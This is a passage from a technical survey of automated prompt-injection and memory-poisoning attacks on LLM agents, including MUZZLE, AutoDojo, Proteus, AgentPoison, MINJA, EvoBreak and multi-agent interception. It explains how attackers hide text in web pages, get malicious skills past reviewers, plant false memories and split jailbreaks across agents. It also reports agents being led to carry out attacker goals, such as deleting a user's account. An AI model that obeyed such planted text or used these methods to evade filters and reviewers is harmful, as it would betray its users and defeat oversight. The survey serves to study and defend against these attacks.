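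On 142 AgentDojo scenarios with an agent running on o3-mini, AgentDojo's hand-written attacks succeeded 38% of the time. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded 63% of the time before any search, and ten iterations of search raised this to 71%. About three-quarters of the improvement came from collecting better starting templates. The starting templates also affected the search, which stopped improving after about four iterations when it began from AgentDojo's own attacks.

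The second benchmark was VWA-adv, which tests web agents that read both text and images. Wang, Siu and colleagues report a 70% success rate against GPT-4o on this benchmark, compared with 36% for hand-written attacks. However, their table lists 60% for the five best templates. The 70% may include every scenario in which any template succeeded during the search.

The five best AgentDojo templates also worked on 65% of new scenarios with o3-mini, but they transferred poorly to some other models. They succeeded 19% of the time on GPT-4o and 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 25% and 8% for the hand-written attacks. Wang, Siu and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler prompts. All of these models are now obsolete, but RL-Hammer's attackers also transferred poorly to some models.

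### Hidden text on web pages: AdvAgent and Genesis

Many web agents read a page's source code, which visitors don't normally see. AdvAgent (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), first released as AdvWeb, trains a language model to write text for a chosen field in that code. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make it more likely to write the better one in each pair. The training happens beforehand, so the attacker doesn't adapt to the task it is attacking.

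The attack changes one detail of the agent's action. If the user asks for a lunch table at noon, the agent still fills in the booking form, but it enters one o'clock. The hidden text contains a placeholder for the time, so the attacker can switch to two o'clock without a new search. The page also has to look unchanged to a person, so the attacker makes the text fully transparent or puts it in parts of the code that browsers don't display. This requires control over the page's code, which the operator of a malicious website has but someone who can only post a review usually doesn't.

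*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same attack setting and adds a strategy library. For each new task, the attacker retrieves the ten stored strategies whose original tasks were most similar. A language model randomly alters the strategies that scored below 5 and combines the strengths of those that scored above 5. The attacker then uses the results to write the hidden text. An attempt scores 10 if the agent takes exactly the action the attacker intended. Otherwise, a judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions and scores the attempt from 1 to 9. Another model then summarises the lesson, either in words or as a short program, and stores it with the score.

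The table shows the share of 600 test tasks on which each method's attack succeeded within ten attempts against SeeAct, a web agent that reads both a page's code and a screenshot of it. Zhang, He and colleagues ran AdvAgent themselves.

| Model running the agent | AdvAgent | Genesis, starting with no library | Genesis, with a library from 240 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 44.5% | 53.0% |
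| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.0% | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 19.3% | 24.0% |

AdvAgent also trained on the 240 tasks, so it is most fairly compared with the last column. The library was less useful against GPT-5, especially when it came from attacks on another model. Libraries built from attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini reached 21.5% and 20.8% on GPT-5, barely better than starting without a library.

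Genesis did almost as well without genetic selection and recombination when it could read the agent's full responses from earlier tasks. Removing the scores it uses to decide which strategies to alter or combine cut its success rate on GPT-4o from 53.0% to 35.1%. Storing the full responses in its library in place of the scores brought the rate back up to 50.8%.

The tasks in both projects come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web sessions. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *MUZZLE* that AdvAgent's tests use frozen copies of pages. Each attempt then requires one decision by the agent instead of a whole run, but the test can't show whether the agent would have reached the page or kept pursuing the attacker's goal afterwards.

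### Choosing the place: MUZZLE

Suppose the user again asks an email agent to summarise today's messages, and the attacker wants the agent to add a lunch appointment to the calendar. This time the attacker can put the planted text in either the message or an attached agenda. A checker inspects the calendar after each run, and the attacker can also read the trace.

| Attempt | Place of the text | New calendar entry? | What the trace shows | What to change next |
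|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attached agenda | No | The agent read the message but never opened the attachment | The place |
| 2 | Message | No | The email tool returned the planted text, and the agent reported it as a stranger's proposal | The wording |
| 3 | Message, with the appointment reworded as part of the summary | Yes | The agent read the text and then called the calendar tool | Nothing |

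An attacker that saw only the calendar would see the same score of zero for the first two attempts, and could use its whole budget rewording an attachment that the agent never opens. The trace would also show a partial failure, such as an email tool that returns only the first few lines of a message and cuts off the planted text.

MUZZLE automates this reasoning for web agents. Syros and colleagues call its access black-box because it needs no inside knowledge of the agent's design, but it records all the traffic between the agent and its language model, which makes it grey-box. It works as follows:

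1. It runs the agent on the user's task with nothing planted and records what the agent reads. In a separate run, it gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to learn which steps the goal takes on that website.
2. A model ranks the parts of the pages that the agent encountered. It favours places that the agent will notice, that an ordinary user can edit and that hold enough text.
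3. MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the best place and runs the user's task again, to find the first request to the language model that contains the placeholder.
4. It takes that single request, replaces the placeholder with a candidate attack, and asks the model for its next step. It rewrites the attack with a version of PAIR until the model starts to depart from the user's task.
5. It plants the resulting text and runs the whole task. If the attack fails, a judge checks whether the text reached the model. If the model received the text and ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the text was missing or incomplete, MUZZLE tries the next place.

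The fourth step avoids running the agent in full for every rewording. One successful search took about 15 minutes, including five to run the agent, five to prepare the test websites and two to search for wording.

Syros and colleagues tested separately how much place and wording contributed to an attack's success, using the goal of adding an outsider to a software project. They turned off the feedback in step 5 and ran each version five times. Attacks in randomly chosen places always failed. Attacks in the title of an issue (a post reporting a problem with the software) also always failed, because they were too long for the title field. In places chosen from the trace, plain instructions and a fixed template failed every time, while the optimised text succeeded in two of the five runs. Five runs on one goal is a small sample, but the failures have clear causes.

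The ranking can also be wrong. Syros and colleagues write that it consistently placed comments above titles, but the sample ranking in their appendix puts the title first. Feedback from failed runs can correct such a mistake. In the main experiment, 9 of the 18 complete successes came on the first try and 5 more after one revision.

MUZZLE's main reported result is 44 distinct attacks. This equals the total number of successful runs in the paper's tables, so it includes repeated successes with the same goal, website and agent. MUZZLE was run five times on each of 20 such combinations, 100 runs in all, and succeeded at least once on 19 of them.

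With GPT-4o, the BrowserUse agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs but completed it in only 18, often because it returned to the user's task partway through. On a discussion forum, GPT-4.1 adopted the goal in 10 of 15 runs and completed it every time. A test that measured only the agent's next action would not show this difference between the models. Some attacks crossed from one website to another. In one, text planted in a software project led the agent to log in to the forum, which was unrelated to the user's request, and delete the user's account there.

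These agents had no dedicated defences, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, so the success rates don't show how current products would do. *Conartist* (2026), a later attacker for agents that operate computers, uses an adapted version of MUZZLE for comparison. This version still checks whether the planted text appears in the trace, but it gets at most three places and three attempts per case.

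Syros and colleagues also ran nine detectors on pages containing MUZZLE's attacks, which had not been developed to evade detection. Only one detector caught more than a third of the attacks, and it also flagged 98% of the clean pages.

### One text for many tasks: AutoDojo

MUZZLE knows the user's task in advance. Someone who posts a review doesn't know which agents will read it or what their users will have asked for. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, therefore look for a single text that works across many tasks. If $C$ is a set of user tasks in which the agent reads the same place, the score of a text $x$ is the number of tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal $g$:

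$$S_C(x) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\,g \text{ is achieved in task } c \text{ with text } x\,]$$

The attacker sees only this total. It doesn't learn which tasks succeeded, why the others failed or what defence the agent has. Ma and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker who diverts payments can count the ones that arrive. A total is more informative than a single bit because the attacker can use it to tell a text that worked once by luck from one that works reliably.

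The search starts with existing attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the five best texts so far with their scores, guesses what kind of defence is active, and writes one new text. The program tests it and adds it to the ranking. After six rounds, the program returns the best new text. Ma and colleagues ran this search on 389 AgentDojo cases, so six rounds took up to 2,334 agent runs for each combination of agent and defence, not counting the tests of the starting attacks.

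PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences resembling injected instructions, stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. AutoDojo's texts got past it and succeeded in 28.0% of cases when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The rate was much lower on newer models, at 10.5% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku also resisted 98% of the attacks with no filter, so its low rate is mostly due to the model itself.

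The successful texts got past the filter because they didn't look like instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker's text imitated ordinary billing details. In the calendar scenario, the equivalent would be a false entry in a schedule that the user wants copied. In both cases the user has already authorised the action, so the attacker only needs to supply the wrong details.

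This suggests that vague requests are riskier. To test this, Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks into three groups. Tasks in the first group specify the action and all its details (adding lunch with Sam at noon on Friday). Those in the second specify the action but leave details to a document (adding the lunch mentioned in Sam's email). Those in the third leave even the action open (doing whatever Sam asks for in an email). With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases in the first group, 31% in the second and 54% in the third.

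The third group contained only four user tasks. On AgentDyn, which has twelve such tasks, the rates in the three groups without a defence were 26%, 69% and 82% with GPT-4o-mini, but 24%, 66% and 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence that precise requests are safer is therefore fairly good, but the difference between the two vaguer groups is less certain. ASPIRE also had high success rates on requests to handle any follow-ups, which fits this pattern.

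More feedback didn't always help AutoDojo. Its success rate against the PIGuard filter fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues also gave the attacker the filter's scores and told it whether the filter had removed a text or the agent had ignored it. They attribute the drop to the attacker concentrating on getting past the filter, which produced texts too weak to influence the agent. Chance may also have played a part, since the difference is about 18 cases and they ran each version once. MUZZLE can respond to a similar diagnosis by moving the text, but AutoDojo's places are fixed, so it can only change the wording, trading influence on the agent against getting past the filter.

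AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the attacks it started from. With no defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 50% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while AutoDojo's texts succeeded 35% of the time. Ma and colleagues required the search to return a new text even if an old one was better, to measure what the search added. A real attacker would keep whichever text worked better. The new texts were most useful against filters and less useful against defences that restrict what the agent may do.

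### Skills that have to pass a review: Proteus

A skill is a package of instructions and code that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. Its documentation enters the agent's context, like a planted message, but its code can also run directly. Marketplaces can review skills automatically before anyone installs them, so an attacker's skill has to pass the review and still cause the intended effect later.

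*Proteus* searches over the whole package for a version that passes review and also does what the attacker wants. As a harmless example, suppose the attacker wants a skill that formats meeting notes to add a lunch appointment that its description doesn't mention. In each round, the reviewer returns a list of findings and a verdict $b$, which is 1 if the package passes. An agent then uses the package in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and a checker sets $\ell$ to 1 if the appointment appears. The attempt succeeds only if both $b$ and $\ell$ are 1.

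Proteus gives the attacker both the reviewer's findings and the record of the run. A search guided only by the reviewer's verdict or only by the effect on the calendar might end with a harmless skill that passes review or a harmful one that no marketplace would accept. If the reviewer rejects the package, the findings identify the parts it flagged. If the package passes but no appointment appears in the calendar, the record can show whether the sandbox blocked the action. The attacker then revises the code, the documentation or the way the skill produces the effect, and it can also split the behaviour across several skills that work together. This is grey-box access, but an outsider could have much of it, because the reviewers in the tests are open-source and anyone can run them privately before submitting a skill.

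The experiments covered eight combinations of two reviewers, two target models and two attacker models. Each started from 20 packages and allowed five rounds of revision. Between 40% and 90% of the packages eventually passed review and caused the intended effect. After each first success, the attacker looked for other ways to produce the same effect, then tried the same structure on new goals. This phase, which didn't count towards the five rounds, produced 438 more successful packages.

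In that phase, one reviewer, SkillVetter, passed at least 93% of the packages in every configuration. Against the stronger reviewer, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, at most 41.3% both passed and caused the intended effect. The SkillVetter figure counts only passing, so the two figures don't show exactly how much stronger AI-Infra-Guard is. Of the successful skills developed against AI-Infra-Guard, 87.7% also passed SkillVetter without modification.

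*Proteus* measures the attacker's learning between rounds by the slope of its cumulative success rate over the five rounds, and treats a slope above 0.10 as a sign of strong learning. Such a slope is weak evidence of learning because a cumulative rate can never fall. An attacker with no memory and a constant 20% chance of success per round would reach 20%, 36%, 49%, 59% and 67%, a slope of about 0.12. A better test is to compare an attacker that receives the detailed findings with one that receives only the reviewer's accept-or-reject verdict. *Proteus* includes this comparison and reports a substantially steeper slope with the detailed findings.

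## Searching over what an agent remembers

Most of the attacks so far have to work while the agent is reading the planted text. If the agent has long-term memory, the text can also take effect later, in a session unrelated to the page or email it came from. The attacker then searches over memory entries, or over whatever it can use to create them.

Agents need long-term memory because a language model starts each session without any record of earlier ones. In some systems, the agent or a separate memory manager saves the whole exchange during or after a session. Others save extracted facts (such as "Sam prefers to meet at noon") or lessons about how to do a task. Some products put every saved entry in the model's prompt. More typically, when a new request arrives, a program converts it into an embedding, finds the few entries with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. An agent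 can use a company's documents in the same way, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation.

### Three steps to an effect

Suppose a stranger's email is meant to make an agent remember that the user wants lunch with Sam added to every week's calendar. The agent first has to store this false preference. The memory system then has to retrieve it for a later request, such as planning next week, and the agent has to act on it. If the chances of these steps are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, each measured among the cases that got past the previous step, the attack succeeds 27% of the time:

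$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.27$$

Perfecting the first step would raise this only to 30%, compared with 45% for the last step and 54% for retrieval. The attacker therefore gains most by focusing its search on the weakest step, which it can find only by measuring each step separately.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) did this for six models in *Hidden in Memory*. They gave each assistant a document designed to make it save a false memory about its user, then tested whether such memories affected new conversations. The table shows results for two of the models when later requests were on a related topic. Each of the last two columns includes only cases that reached that step.

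| Model and type of false memory | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, preferences and beliefs | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4, actions with tools | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferences and beliefs | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, actions with tools | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

GPT-5.4 stores almost everything, so an attacker trying to change its picture of the user's preferences has the most to gain from improving the last step. For attacks on Sonnet 4.6 that target tool actions, the obstacle is getting the false memory stored. Across the six models, the whole chain succeeded 41–74% of the time for preferences and beliefs and 3–66% of the time for tool actions. When the later request was unrelated, the system retrieved the false memory at most 18% of the time.

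The chance of retrieval also depends on the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences of sessions and planted text in one tool result near the start. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent, four of the five memory systems stored some form of the text in about 98% of runs. A-MEM, which searches notes on past sessions, then retrieved it in 90% of later sessions. Graphiti, which returns short facts about how things are related, retrieved it in only 33%. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word but did not include it in the facts it returned.

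### AgentPoison: searching for a trigger

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) skips the storing step by letting the attacker write a few entries directly into the memory or document base, which is realistic if the agent relies on something like a public wiki. The attacker searches for a trigger, a short phrase that goes into both the planted entries and the later request. Without the trigger, the agent should behave normally. The attacker also has white-box access to the embedder, the model that produces the embeddings.

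The search tries to give requests that contain the trigger a region of embedding space to themselves. The planted entries contain the trigger too, so they become the nearest neighbours of those requests, while ordinary requests still find ordinary entries. Let $E$ be the embedder, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ the centres of the clusters that ordinary entries form, and $q \oplus x$ a request $q$ with the trigger $x$ added. Over a sample of requests $Q$, the search minimises

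$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\rVert,$$

where $\bar E(x)$ is the average position of the triggered requests. The first term rewards distance from ordinary entries, and the second penalises triggered requests for being spread out.

To see how the terms interact, suppose embeddings are points on a line, with one cluster of ordinary entries at 0, and $\lambda = 1$. A trigger that moves two requests to 4 and 6 scores −5 + 1 = −4. A trigger that moves them to 2 and 10 scores −6 + 4 = −2. The search selects the first because its score is lower, although the second moves the requests further on average.

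The search works as follows:

1. A language model suggests several starting phrases related to the agent's task.
2. For each phrase, the program picks a token at random and uses gradients to list promising replacements, much as GCG does.
3. It favours replacements that read naturally and filters out those that make the agent less likely to take the attacker's chosen action.
4. It keeps the best few phrases and repeats.

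The table shows the results with GPT-3.5 and one type of embedder. Retrieval counts as successful only if every retrieved entry was planted. The action rate covers only successful retrievals, and the final effect is the actual consequence, such as a collision in the driving simulation.

| Agent | Planted entries | Retrieval | Attacker's action | Final effect | Normal accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
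| Driving | 20 in 23,000 (0.09%) | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.6%, 91.1% |
| Question answering | 4 in 10,000 (0.04%) | 65.5% | 73.6% | 58.6% | 66.7%, 65.7% |
| Health records | 2 in 700 (0.29%) | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 73.0%, 72.9% |

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of entries poisoned. The 80% figure matches the average retrieval rate (81.2%), but the final effect occurred 62.6% of the time. The poisoning rate for health records was about three times the 0.1% limit.

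Even the final effect may overstate what the planted entries did. With another embedder, a rival method filled the question-answering agent's retrieved examples with planted entries only 2.8% of the time, yet it scored 44.4% on final effect. That agent got about 40% of its questions wrong without an attack, so some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes. The evidence on retrieval is stronger, since removing the first term of the objective lowered retrieval for question answering from 65.5% to 25.5%.

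In practice, the attacker's main difficulty would be getting the trigger into somebody else's request.

### MINJA: planting records by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs neither the write access nor the trigger. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The agent stores each request with its own reasoning and uses similar past cases as examples.

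Suppose the attacker wants people who ask about one café's opening hours to get another café's. A plain question would only add a correct record to the agent's memory, so the attacker attaches a claim that connects the two cafés. Before looking up the wrong café, the agent repeats this connection in its reasoning, a step that Dong and colleagues call a bridging step. The attacker then asks similar questions, removing more of the claim each time. The agent keeps making the connection because it now retrieves its own earlier records as examples. The final records pair an ordinary question with faulty reasoning, and the agent is likely to retrieve them when someone else asks something similar.

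MINJA has no feedback loop because it shortens the claim on a fixed schedule of four or five cuts, whatever the agent does. On agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, an average of 98.2% of the attacker's questions still produced the intended faulty reasoning, as did 76.8% of later questions about the chosen subject. The rate for later questions ranged from 57% for one hospital database to 99% for a shopping agent.

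These memories contained few ordinary records. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on that hospital database fell from 69% to 31%, but its success rate on the shopping agent barely changed. They suspect that hospital questions are so short and alike that ordinary records crowd out the planted ones.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this competition more directly. With an empty memory, MINJA succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When they started the memory with six correct records, two of them about the patient under attack, the rates fell to about 7% and 0%. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised them to 38% and 27%, but with six correct records and four planted ones, the agent was probably retrieving its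 whole memory. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the study used a single pair of patients and matched records by spelling instead of embeddings. The study still suggests that MINJA's original results depended on a nearly empty memory.

### Agents that learn from experience

Some agents also store lessons. After a task, the model reviews what it did and writes a rule or a reusable skill. An attacker can plant a bad lesson using only correct information.

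*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents cases where an unusual method is right but doesn't generalise, together with warnings about the consequences of not using it. Suppose an office clock runs an hour fast, so an agent has to subtract an hour from every appointment it copies. If it concludes that it should always subtract an hour, it will get everyone else's appointments wrong. In mathematics, *OEP* reduced the accuracy of a GPT-4o agent from 93% to 39%, and that of a GPT-5.4 agent from 99% to 29%.

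Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that more capable agents may be more vulnerable. On their medical questions, however, the more capable GPT-5.4 lost 24 percentage points while GPT-4o lost 41. The two agents also ran on different software. OEP is a one-shot attack, because the attacker filters its cases beforehand and doesn't revise them after seeing what the target learned.

EvoBreak, from *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), revises its plan. The attacker gives the target agent a series of harmless tasks and reads the lesson the agent stores after each one. It can't edit these lessons, but it needs grey-box access to read them.

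Suppose the agent must never write limericks. The attacker might first ask it to explain how five-line verse works and then to find words that rhyme. If the lesson stored in memory leaves out the order of the rhymes, the next task covers that. Once the attacker judges the lessons complete, it opens a new session and phrases the forbidden request to match them. Together the lessons help the agent break the rule, even though none of them breaks it alone.

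The attacker is a 9-billion-parameter model that the team fine-tuned on successful attacks and then trained with GRPO. Across two agent designs, two target models and two sets of harmful requests, EvoBreak succeeded 86% of the time. The best rival method was ReNeLLM, which rewrites a single prompt and succeeded 62% of the time. On agents running GPT-5-mini, AgentPoison averaged 52% and MINJA 30%, although neither was designed for jailbreaks.

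The team also removed parts of the method, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target and the requests from JailbreakBench. These are averages over six settings:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full EvoBreak | 89% |
| Final request not rephrased | 66% |
| Fixed plan, ignoring the stored lessons | 64% |
| No training of the attacker | 55% |
| Rephrased request only, with no planted lessons | 29% |

Reading each lesson before choosing the next task added about 25 points. Training added even more, and the untrained attacker did worse than ReNeLLM, which averaged 69% in the same settings. EvoBreak's lead over other methods therefore doesn't come only from combining lessons.

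The best evidence that the combination matters comes from a test that varied how many of the planted lessons the agent kept. The attack's success rate stayed low when the agent kept a small share of them and rose steeply as the set neared completion. It is less certain that each lesson was harmless, because a language model judged that.

Defences that learn can also learn bad rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes a new rule after each attack it recognises. The attacker sends a genuine attack to make the defence write an overly broad rule. For example, after blocking one planted lunch appointment, the defence might block every appointment that arrives by email.

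### When the result comes too late

In the original lunch scenario, the checker inspects the calendar as soon as the run ends. When the attack relies on the agent's memory, the appointment may appear weeks later or never, and an outside attacker may have no way to find out. Even in a laboratory, each attempt takes several sessions, and a final score of zero doesn't show which of the three steps failed.

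One response is to reward an earlier step. Pulipaka and colleagues had one model propose wordings and another explain why the assistant hadn't stored the memory. They separately rewrote the memories to bring their embeddings closer to those of likely requests, but they didn't optimise whether the assistant acted on them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, assume no feedback from the victim, so they train their attacker, MemGhost, on a stand-in agent and reward it for planting the memory rather than for the later effect. Rewarding the first step helps only to the extent that success there predicts success at the last step. GPT-5.4, for example, stored nearly every false preference but acted on fewer than half of those it retrieved.

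Yang and colleagues instead simulated the later sessions. Their optimiser, GPT-5.6-Sol, read a description of the memory system, tried planted texts in practice sequences, and received the agent's later behaviour along with some evidence of what the memory contained. With the Letta memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose from 15% to 46%. Letta stored the text slightly less often, but the agent acted on retrieved text 64% of the time instead of 24%. With Mem0, storing also improved, from 61% to 77%. The optimiser made little difference with Graphiti, where retrieval fell from 33% to 31% and the share of later tasks affected rose from 8% to 9%.

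Stage-by-stage feedback is most valuable when each attempt takes a lot of computation. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that write their own skills. The attacker slips tasks into the set the agent learns from, and each attempt requires a full round of learning by a stand-in agent. An optimiser guided mainly by final success averaged a 28.8% success rate, and scored zero in three of eight settings. It had access to the resulting skills and transcripts, but no feedback identifying which step had failed. One revision raised the rate at which the attacker's rule got into a skill from 40% to 80%, but the agent then stopped loading that skill.

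Lin and colleagues' own attacker, BadEvolve, checks four stages: whether the rule gets into a skill, whether the agent loads the skill, whether it follows the rule, and whether following it has the intended effect. BadEvolve undoes revisions that make things worse and keeps notes on them to avoid repeating them. They report that it does substantially better than the simpler optimiser.

The attacks differ in what they learn from, and two of them don't adapt to the target at all:

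| Attack | What the attacker controls | Feedback that changes later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Memory entries and a trigger | Embedding distances and the agent's action |
| MINJA | Its own questions | None |
| OEP | Its own example cases | None from the target |
| EvoBreak | Its own tasks | The lesson stored after each task |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document | Whether the assistant stored the memory, and why not |
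| MemGhost | One email | A score for the stored entry, during training on a stand-in |
| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | Behaviour in simulated later sessions |
| BadEvolve | Some of the agent's practice tasks | Success at each of four stages, on a stand-in |

The planted entry's influence also faded with time in four of the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested over sequences of up to 60 sessions. Letta was the exception, probably because it keeps a core memory permanently in the prompt. But when its memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta retrieved the planted text in only 8% of later sessions, down from 56%, and the attack never worked. With another system, Memora, the attack affected 5% of later tasks, but it affected at least one task in 45% of the sequences.

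When an agent acts on a planted memory, it may also store a record of what it did, which creates a new copy of the planted instruction. With A-MEM, such copies were involved in 40% of the sessions that retrieved the original planted text or a copy, and in 63% after optimisation.

### Protecting the memory

Defences against prompt injection mostly look for instructions to the agent, but a poisoned memory entry may look like an ordinary fact. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) therefore recommends controlling what the agent may write to memory. For instance, a calendar assistant could accept standing instructions only from its user.

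Filtering suspicious content is harder. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for the specific kind of substitution MINJA makes in hospital queries. It caught 131 of 135 attacks on one database but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. When asked to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the attacks on the first database but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

Sunil and colleagues had a model give each new memory entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with perfect scores, and 54 of them were poisoned.

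Results in *MemPoison* (2026) are somewhat better. Without a defence, poisoned memories changed the responses of ten agents 55–67% of the time. Cleaning the memory lowered the overall rate to 27%, but the rate still ranged from 8% on the first of the benchmark's three levels to 37% on the third.

Another option is to warn the assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to write instructions against saving memories from outside documents. These instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6%, but an attacker that searched against the new instructions raised it to 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false memories from either attacker, so how well a warning works depends heavily on the model.

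Some defences suit only certain kinds of memory. A-MemGuard looks for retrieved memories that disagree with the others. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), it can't be applied to systems that store bare facts, because bare facts contain no reasoning to compare. The same paper points out that removing duplicates would stop Zombie Agents, an earlier attack that has to store the same text hundreds of times.

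Checking memory entries one at a time is a poor defence against EvoBreak, because its lessons are meant to look harmless individually. *MemAudit* (2026) instead tries to identify which stored memories were responsible after an agent has done something harmful. An audit might not need to find every planted lesson, because EvoBreak's success fell steeply when even part of the set was missing.

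## Searching over messages between agents

Some products split a job among several agents. Each agent has its own instructions and tools, and the designer decides which agents can write to which. For example, an email agent might read the inbox and send a summary to a calendar agent, which adds any appointments to the calendar. The calendar agent sees only the summary, not the inbox. If a stranger's email gets the email agent to include a lunch appointment in the summary, the request reaches the calendar agent from another part of the same system, which may make it seem more trustworthy than the original email.

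He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, describe such a system by listing, for each agent, who can write to it and whom it can write to. They tested four structures:

- In a chain, each agent writes only to the next one, and the last agent gives the answer.
- In a tree, agents with the same parent discuss the task and send their conclusions up to the parent. The parents then discuss the answer among themselves.
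- In a complete structure, every agent can write to every other.
- In a random structure, a program draws new connections for each task.

### One bad agent or one bad link

An attacker may control one of the agents or something that an agent reads. The stranger who emails the lunch request controls what an agent reads, and so does an ordinary user who types a jailbreak into the system. An attacker who controls neither may instead intercept the email agent's summary and change it before the calendar agent receives it.

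Altering messages in transit requires access to whatever carries them. Such access is more plausible when the agents run on different organisations' servers than when a single program runs them all. Digital signatures, which let the receiver detect changes, should stop most such tampering. They wouldn't help if the email agent itself had written the misleading summary, because its signature would be genuine.

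### Rewriting intercepted messages

In the agent-in-the-middle attack by He, Lin and colleagues, the attacker is a language model that intercepts the messages to one agent, the victim. It knows the task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use. At each exchange, it reads the new messages, judges how far its previous instruction has advanced its goal, and sends the victim a new instruction that suits the victim's role:

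$$I^t = A(I^{t-1}, M^t, G)$$

Here $I^t$ is the instruction at exchange $t$, $M^t$ the intercepted messages and $G$ the goal.

Suppose three agents are discussing what to put in the calendar, and the attacker tells one of them to propose lunch. The other two object that nobody asked for it. The attacker intercepts their objections and, in its next instruction, describes the lunch as a follow-up from a meeting. PAIR would try the new wording in a fresh conversation, but here the other agents can still see the first proposal.

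The team tested attacks that aimed either to make the system refuse every task or to change its output in a specific way. For programming tasks, the attacker had to make the system's code include an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. For multiple-choice questions, it had to move the answer four letters along the alphabet, such as from A to E. The questions come from MMLU, which offers only options A to D, so the altered answer was never one of the choices. The table shows attack success rates against systems built with AutoGen, a common framework, with GPT-4o running the agents.

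| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers to biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Extra function in code | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal of biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal of programming tasks | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

The structure made a large difference only for the altered answers, which the other agents could easily recognise as wrong. An extra function doesn't stop the program from working, so the other agents had less reason to object to it.

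He, Lin and colleagues conclude that chains are the most vulnerable and that discussion makes a system more resilient, but the victim's position seems to explain much of the difference between structures. In the complete structure, the victim was the second of three agents to speak. When the team attacked the third agent instead, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly higher than in the chain. In the tree, moving the attack from a child to a parent raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. Discussion apparently gives little protection if no honest agent speaks after the victim.

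Attack success also differed between two existing systems for writing software. MetaGPT, which works as a chain, produced the attacker's code at least 75% of the time, whichever agent was the victim. ChatDev never produced it when the victim was the simulated chief executive or product officer, but did so 45–69% of the time when the victim was the technology officer or the programmer. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, which restricts what agents can pass on, and only the technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding phase.

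These experiments don't show how much the attacker gains by adapting, because they include no version with a fixed message. In the three-agent chain, the victim receives only one message, so the attacker has no earlier instruction to learn from, yet success there was among the highest. Success also depended on the instructions that people wrote for the attacker. On the biology questions in the complete structure, the most persuasive of three versions succeeded 43.9% of the time and the least persuasive 13.6%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the rates are mainly useful for comparing structures.

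### Sending an attack in pieces

*Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can write to one agent but wants to jailbreak another that outsiders can't contact. The agents pass on whatever they receive. Each link carries a limited number of tokens and may delay messages, and some links have a filter that blocks suspicious text. The attacker therefore has to split a long attack into pieces, often sent by several routes, that work in whatever order they arrive.

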